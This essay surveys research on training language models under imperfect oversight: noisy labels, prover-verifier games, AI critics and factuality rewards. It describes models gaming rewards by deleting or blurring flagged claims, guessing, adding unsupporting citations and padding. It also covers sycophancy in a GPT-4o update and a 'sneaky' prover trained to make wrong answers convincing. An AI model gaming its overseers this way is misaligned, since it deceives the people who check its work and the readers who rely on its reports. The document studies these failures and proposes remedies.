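| Chance that a label is wrong | Information per label | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
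|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 21.6% | 9.9% |

Three overseers who are each wrong 20% of the time are together about as reliable as one who is wrong 10% of the time. When an overseer is wrong 30% of the time, it takes more than eight labels to give the model as much information as one perfect label.

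Reinforcement learning can average out random errors without a vote, because the model makes many attempts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of GRPO and found that the outcome depends on

J = (share of good attempts that pass) − (share of bad attempts that pass)

J is the share of sound reports a doctor passes minus the share of faulty ones. If J is above zero, errors slow the model's learning but don't change where it ends up. An easily confused doctor who passes 60% of sound reports and 40% of faulty ones, for example, has a J of 0.2. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. This happens when a doctor distrusts caution and passes 50% of sound reports but 60% of confident, faulty ones, which gives a J of −0.1.

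Experiments with a 3-billion-weight model that wrote Python programs reproduced the turning point at a J of zero. But real training runs end, so a model that learns more slowly finishes with a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8% with clean labels. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0% when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong approvals.

How the errors fall within a group of attempts also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupted its rewards. When they reversed all the rewards in 20% of groups, the final scores stayed within about one percentage point of normal, and with 30% they stayed within about two points, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow larger losses. When they instead reversed the rewards of 10% of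 individual attempts, the model's best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%.

GRPO's comparisons within a group probably explain some of this difference. If all eight reports in a group are sound and the overseer wrongly flags all eight, every advantage is zero and the flags do no harm. If the overseer instead has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each report independently, 57% of such groups will contain at least one wrong flag. When exactly one report is flagged, GRPO's scaling gives it an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from a sound report.

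### Errors that more labels repeat

Voting and repeated attempts don't help with an error that the overseer makes every time. If nine doctors never learned survival analysis, all nine will have trouble with the same sentence, and their majority vote will be no better than one doctor's judgment.

AI overseers are especially likely to share errors. Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two. A developer who adds eight more AI judges to a panel may therefore gain very little. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper and found that about 21% of pairs matched when both reviewers were AIs, against about 3% when both were human.

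Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, so their encouraging result doesn't cover fixed blind spots. They came closer to that situation when they replaced the tests with a second model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The learner started at 48.7%. Its best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, which was half the learner's size. The learner therefore improved a great deal even with the weaker judge, but not nearly as much as it did with accurate labels. Each result comes from one training run.

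Consistent wrong approvals are more dangerous than consistent wrong rejections, because the model can learn to produce whatever the overseer wrongly approves.

### Teaching clarity with a score

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a weak overseer to teach a strong model to write clearer solutions to school mathematics problems. The overseer never explained what was unclear. The researchers wanted to improve legibility, meaning how easily an overseer can follow and check an answer.

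In the game, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a small model called the verifier scores each one on how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, with labels that come from the known answers.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles, which its instructions switch between. As the "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
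3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

If the verifier gave high scores for neat layout alone, the sneaky prover would soon produce neat solutions with wrong answers, and the verifier would have to learn to check the reasoning. The helpful prover then has to write solutions whose reasoning passes that check. In the version that worked best, any solution the verifier scored below average got a reward of −1, even if its answer was correct.

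To test whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. They first tested a prover trained only for correct answers, which had begun to solve each problem in several ways at once and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the untrained model's. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as the untrained model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

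This is good evidence that a bare number can teach a model to be clear, and that what is clear to a small model can also be clear to a person. But the experiment used known answers, which a weaker overseer usually lacks, to train the verifier and help set the prover's reward. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people didn't get significantly better at judging its solutions. That result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have tired or improved with practice. The same pilot suggested that the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot.

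The verifier also had to be the right size. Training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense when the verifier was ten times smaller than the main one. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a large verifier can check solutions that aren't clearly written. Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each size, so these limits are tentative.

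The clearer prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the prover trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. This loss of accuracy in exchange for clarity is called the legibility tax.

### Leaving the solver alone

The prover uses the same written steps to work out the answer and to persuade the verifier, so pressure to keep those steps simple can make the prover worse at solving problems.

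In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check. The translator also has a "sneaky" role, in which it argues for a wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
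| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The ordinary game may look worse here than it should, because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also used small, old models. They observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but ran no tests with people, so we don't know whether a doctor, say, could judge them more accurately.

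A translation counts as faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, even by different reasoning. An overseer who checks the translation may therefore be checking an argument the solver never used. This may not matter for a proof, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who thought of it. It matters more when the overseer wants to know why a model recommended a drug.

The translator also had to write up the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. When the solver was wrong, an above-average score from the verifier lowered the translator's reward, but a below-average score always lowered it more. The reward therefore encouraged the translator to make wrong answers at least moderately convincing and left the verifier to catch them.

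### Giving the overseer a critic

Developers can help the overseer read the text instead of making the text easier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write critiques of code for the people who label ChatGPT's training data. CriticGPT found more of the bugs that colleagues had deliberately inserted than these experienced programmers did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

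CriticGPT also invented faults much more often than people did. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a safe folder. CriticGPT correctly warned that the program checked only how the folder's name began, so a folder with a similar name could get through. It also exaggerated, warning that opening the file in read-only mode might create "unintended vulnerabilities". Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments, and the edited critiques contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's own but more than critiques people wrote unaided.

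In a separate test on difficult programming contest problems, people had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution, while the critic got only one attempt to find the bug in the incorrect one.

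AI and human reviewers miss different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of committee members after the AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviews. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

Overseers who read the same critique may stop making independent judgments. In a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A result from one paper is weak evidence, but if a critic pulls every overseer towards the same opinion, it turns random errors into consistent ones, which voting can't remove. Overseers could reduce this effect by giving their own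 flag before they see the critique.

### Judging and explaining as separate skills

An overseer can be good at spotting bad answers but poor at explaining what is wrong with them. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models. Its critic wrote a critique, including a verdict, of an answer from another model of the same size, which then revised the answer.

Xi and colleagues trained a critic for a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They first rewarded the critic according to whether the revised answer was right, which produced critics that judged answers poorly. Two versions of this reward led to critics that left wrong answers alone. A third version gave five times as much reward for correcting a wrong answer as for preserving a right one, and led to critics that caused the model to abandon right answers. They got better results by first training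 the critic to judge answers, then rewarding it for both good verdicts and good revisions.

| Critic's training | Correct verdicts | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | | 36.9% |
| Imitating example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Then rewards for verdicts | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Then rewards for verdicts and revisions | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Training on verdicts alone improved the critic's verdicts by 12 points but the revised answers by less than two. A critic that correctly marks an answer as wrong must also give useful feedback for the revision to improve. Repeating both stages raised the figures to 86.5% for verdicts and 51.0% for revised answers.

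Bad critiques can be worse than none. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the critic trained only to imitate examples gave the right verdict 62.0% of the time, and its critiques lowered the model's score from 50.0% to 46.5%. Bare flags from the same critic might also have done harm, because they would have carried the same wrong verdicts. But Xi and colleagues found that every method did better when a perfect checker supplied the verdicts and the critic only had to explain them. Pairing an overseer that flags problems reliably with a critic that explains them usefully could therefore work well.

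### Flag first, explain later

Rashkin and colleagues' pilot showed that explaining a problem takes much longer than flagging it. McAleese and colleagues' programmers took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code and write a critique. Even checking someone else's critique is slow. Kim and colleagues' scientists spent 469 hours on their ratings, about seven minutes per criticism.

An overseer can save some of this time by flagging first and explaining only if the revision fails. Suppose the doctor needs one minute to flag sentence 17, two minutes to check a revision and ten minutes to write a critique. Explaining at once takes 12 minutes, including the check. Flagging first takes three minutes if the revision works and 15 if it doesn't. If critiques always work, flagging first saves time on average when more than a quarter of flags lead to a successful revision.

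Flagging an answer first and explaining the problem only if the second attempt fails can save the doctor from writing a critique. This works even if the flag teaches the model nothing, since the second attempt may succeed by luck. It also reserves explanations for the cases that need them, where the model probably lacks information that a flag can't supply.

The method depends on the doctor recognising a failed revision. If the doctor wrongly accepts 10% of bad revisions, a model that keeps submitting them has a 41% chance of getting one accepted within five attempts. Allowing one or two attempts with a bare flag is therefore safer than allowing many.

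A doctor who can't identify what is wrong with a sentence can't write a critique of it, but can often ask a question, such as "Which patients are you comparing?", without naming the wrong fault. If the answer doesn't help, the doctor can pass the sentence to a statistician, who then has to explain the faults only in the few sentences that flags and questions couldn't fix.

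## How a model can remove the flag without fixing the fault

If a doctor marks sentence 17 of a report "unsupported", the model may delete the sentence. That removes both the flag and the unsupported comparison. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to a 75-year-old still doesn't know whether it works better at that age, and the report no longer mentions the question.

Whether a model learns to support its claims or to drop them depends on what the reward includes. Suppose a claim adds v to the reward, the overseer flags it with probability q, and each flag subtracts c. Keeping the claim unchanged yields v − cq on average, and deleting it yields 0. Supporting it takes effort k, such as searching for another trial, and lowers the probability of a flag to q′, so it yields v − k − cq′ on average. The table uses v = 1, c = 4, q = 0.6 and q′ = 0.1.

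| What happens to sentence 17 | Average reward | If k = 0.4 | If k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps it | v − cq | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| The model deletes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model finds support | v − k − cq′ | 0.2 | −0.9 |

Finding support is the best choice if it loses less than 0.6 points. Otherwise, deletion is best. If the reward counts only flags, v is 0 and deletion is always best, because the other two choices lose points.

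With these values, the model does better by deleting any claim that the overseer flags more than a quarter of the time, even a true claim that the overseer flags by mistake.

A model can also score higher by making a claim vague. "The drug may help some older patients" might be worth only 0.3, but if the overseer flags it 5% of the time, it scores 0.1 on average. That is more than the model would get by deleting the claim, or by finding support when doing so takes 1.5 off the score.

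The model doesn't have to work any of this out, because training makes whichever version earns more reward more common.

### Students who avoid what they don't understand

Students make similar choices, with grades as the reward. Bowden (2018), in *Comments on Student Papers*, interviewed 47 first-year students at DePaul University before and after they revised an essay. At least one of their instructor's comments confused 35 of them. Students mentioned confusion 62 times in the interviews. They ignored the comment in 17 cases, and in eight they cut the passage or took a different direction, mainly to avoid what they hadn't understood. In another 11, they did exactly what the comment told them without really knowing why. In 19, they worked through the confusion, sometimes by asking the instructor.

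One comment began "Awkward and unclear syntax" and told the student to make the point clear. The student didn't know what "syntax" meant or how to revise the sentences, and left them unchanged. Another student couldn't tell what the instructor meant by "Could possibly?" and decided to rephrase the sentence and hope that fixed the problem. If the new sentence drew no comment, the student still wouldn't know what had been wrong with the old one.

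One student with a B on the draft avoided the effort of rewriting the essay and patched individual errors instead, because a B was good enough and a new version might go off topic again. Several students routinely made small corrections they didn't understand or agree with, because the teacher would be grading the result.

Bowden relied on students' own accounts and counted cutting a passage and changing direction as one category, so the study doesn't show how common deletion is. Some of the cuts may have improved the essays. The instructors were trained in how to comment and often explained their comments, so bare flags might well cause more confusion than theirs did.

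Students seem to have less reason to avoid a mark when the error is easy to fix. Hyland and Hyland (2006), in *Feedback on second language students' writing*, describe a study by Ferris in which students successfully corrected about 80% of marked errors in their next draft and made incorrect changes to 10%. Over a semester, the students also made fewer errors in five areas of grammar. But a student who stops writing conditional sentences will make no mistakes in them, so to rule out avoidance, researchers also have to count how often students use the form correctly.

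### Truthful answers with less in them

Researchers who train models to be factual have the same problem, and some do count what the model gets right. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 models with a pass/fail reward. Software retrieved web pages related to each answer, and a larger model looked for contradictions between the answer and the pages. The answer earned 0 if the larger model found any and 1 otherwise.

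This reward gives no credit for detail, so an almost empty answer can earn full marks. But the larger of the two models, with 8 billion weights, mostly deleted incorrect claims. The average number of incorrect claims in its biographies fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model probably protected the correct claims. When Chen and colleagues compared penalties, a weak one led to very short, uninformative answers, and one three times as strong prevented this.

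Chen and colleagues also tried a graded reward from VeriScore, a method that picks out the checkable claims in an answer and looks for evidence for each one. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, the model's score fell from 54.7% to 42.2% with the graded reward, but only to 53.9% with the pass/fail reward. The graded reward encouraged true but irrelevant facts, and statements so general that they were almost bound to be true. The researchers give examples of this but don't count how often it happened.

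Training with a third reward, an AI judge's rating of overall quality, raised the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The pass/fail label was therefore the hardest of the three to game, perhaps because changing the style earned no reward if the error remained.

Such gains may not hold up elsewhere. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried five other ways of training models to be factual and could not fully reproduce the original results for any of them. When they applied all five to the same Llama model, almost nothing improved significantly over the untrained version. They trained on smaller budgets than the original researchers, so longer training might have done more.

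Of the five methods, FAITH had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.0 before training. The model had been trained with FAITH on short answers to quiz-like questions, and it gave very brief replies when asked for a biography.

### Guessing when "I don't know" counts as wrong

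A model has the opposite incentive if the overseer treats an omission as a failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and a blank has none, so guessing is always the better choice.

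"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper also describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Results from Amatya and colleagues show how much the scoring rule matters. They asked each model 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA. FLAME and FactGRPO are two other training methods they tested. The last column uses a different scoring rule, with 1 point for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know".

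| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when attempted | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | −12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 21.5% | −8.5 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 8.9% | −48.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% | −90.2 |

FAITH got slightly more questions right than the untrained model but gave six times as many wrong answers, so it looks better when only right answers count. FLAME had the highest share of right answers among the questions it attempted because it declined more often, although it got two fewer questions right than the untrained model.

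### Approval from users

A mark of "right" or "wrong" at least refers to the answer, whereas a thumbs-up records only that a user liked it, possibly for reasons unrelated to its quality.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post isolates the effect of the ratings, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

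OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the problem. The update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, then began withdrawing it within days. If developers train a model on users' approval and then test it by asking whether users approve, flattery will improve both its training score and its test results.

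Meta's experiment with heart reactions, described earlier, shows how a model can learn a habit that accompanies approval. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. In the model trained hardest on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye every time.

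The two models trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. That would be especially bad for a model that has to respond to "unclear", because asking may be the only way to find out what the reader didn't understand.

Good style is also easy to mistake for clarity. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model could replace sentence 17 with "The drug's benefits become especially apparent in later life", which reads smoothly but still doesn't specify the benefits or what age "later life" means. An overseer reading quickly might remove the "unclear" flag.

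### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Bare labels can also teach an AI judge to give good verdicts without good reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Developers often reward such judges only for choosing correctly, so a judge that guesses earns the reward half the time, whatever its critique contains.

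Critiques were flawed in 44% of the correct verdicts from one judge model with 7 billion weights, and in 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On mathematics problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because numbers are hard to guess.

In one example, a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. A human reviewer had also chosen the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. A model that revised the second answer using the judge's critique might reorganise it and leave the errors in.

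When Wang and colleagues added a reward for critiques whose main points matched a human reviewer's, the judges' average accuracy on seven tests rose from 61.6% to 64.8%. The critiques also became more specific. In one set of critiques, judges trained with the extra reward used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while judges trained only on verdicts used 1,633 and relied more on general words such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

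But a judge can game the extra reward too, since it is also a score. Wang and colleagues found that this tended to happen when the score measured only how many of the human's points the critique covered. A critique that listed every conceivable fault would score well. So they chose a score that also falls when the critique makes points the human didn't.

A written critique is harder to game than a bare flag if someone checks the revision against it. Suppose the doctor writes, "Cite a trial that separates patients by age, or say that you found none." Deleting sentence 17 clearly does neither. But if software reduces the critique to a score of 4 out of 10, the training algorithm receives only the 4, and the model can learn to make any change that raises it. For example, when Chen and colleagues had their checker rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a pass/fail label, the model learned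 to write in styles that the checker rated more highly.

### Remedies

Developers can make each of these behaviours less rewarding, though the evidence for some remedies is thin.

| Behaviour | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting claims or making them vague | Reward relevant, supported detail | Mixed |
| Guessing | Give credit for "I don't know" | Fewer wrong answers in two studies |
| Citing a source that doesn't support the claim | Compare the claim with the source | Good for facts, untested for citations in these experiments |
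| Writing text that only seems good or clear | Review some answers in full | One missed warning at OpenAI |

**Rewarding detail.** Giving credit for detail makes v positive. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the original paper on FactGRPO, includes

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F)

where T is the number of claims in an answer, F is the number with support and λ sets how much detail counts. A further term rewards answers that an AI judge prefers to a reference answer.

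Suppose one report makes five claims, all supported, and another makes 20, of which 15 are supported. The short report scores higher when λ is 0 (0.83 to 0.71), but the long one scores higher when λ is 0.2 (1.27 to 1.19). Developers therefore have to decide whether ten more supported claims are worth five unsupported ones.

This reward can also favour padding. Amatya and colleagues found that it rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. About 36% of the biographies from their FactGRPO model contained such claims, compared with 36 to 46% of those from the other models that wrote at length, so the training doesn't seem to have made padding more common. It didn't add detail either. The number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9, whereas it rose in the original study. Amatya and colleagues trained for only a tenth as long as the original study did, so this is weak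 evidence against the method.

If a checklist for a medical report includes whether the drug works differently in older patients, a report that leaves out age would lose a point and gain nothing from padding.

**Allowing "I don't know".** Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The values used for sentence 17 give this same 75% rule if the overseer flags only wrong claims, since a right claim earns 1 and a wrong one earns 1 − 4, or −3.

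They propose this rule for tests and don't report results from training with it. Chen and colleagues trained with a similar reward, giving "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, their larger model declined to answer 55.2% of questions after training, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

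If the reward for declining is too high, the model may stop answering. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering scores higher on average than declining only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. In some of their training runs, the model fell back on refusing, though they prevented this by first training it on examples and using a different learning rate.

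If an overseer flags claims that have no footnote, the model can avoid the flag by adding any footnote. Suppose adding a citation that doesn't support sentence 17 subtracts 0.05 from the model's score and lowers the chance of a flag from 60% to 10%. The model ends up with 0.55. Finding real support would subtract 0.4 and leave it with 0.2. If the overseer also opens some of the sources, and each mismatch subtracts 4 like any other flag, real support becomes the better choice once the overseer opens about 9% of them. If finding real support subtracts 1.5 instead, the bad citation remains the best choice until the overseer opens about 14% of the sources, after which deleting the claim is better.

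The experiments on factuality rewards checked facts instead of citations, so they don't show how often models learn to add bad footnotes. They also show that automated checking can be wrong. When Amatya and colleagues examined a sample of VeriScore's decisions by hand, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many of its "unsupported" labels were wrong, and training on them would discourage sound claims.

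Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. Ideally, an overseer who can't find support for a claim should use a different label from one who has found a contradiction. Chen and colleagues penalised only contradictions, which spares true claims that the search failed to support, but also false claims that no retrieved page mentions.

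Reviewing some answers in full can catch faults that the usual flag misses. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to testers' judgments and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when its metrics look good. It hasn't reported how well this works, but its testers' doubts about that update were justified.

Heavy penalties can't always make up for rare reviews when developers use full reviews in training. Suppose a review catches one of eight attempts, and the other seven have equal rewards. GRPO's scaling gives the caught attempt the same advantage whether the penalty is 4 points or 400. The overseer then has to review more attempts, or the developers have to use a method without that scaling.

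A review for clarity should test what the reader understood, because a reader can find a passage clear and still misread it. One of Bowden's students read a paragraph aloud to her roommate, asked her to summarise it in her own words, and kept revising until the roommate could do so easily. An overseer could test sentence 17 in the same way by writing down which patients it compares and what "better" means, then checking those answers against the trial.
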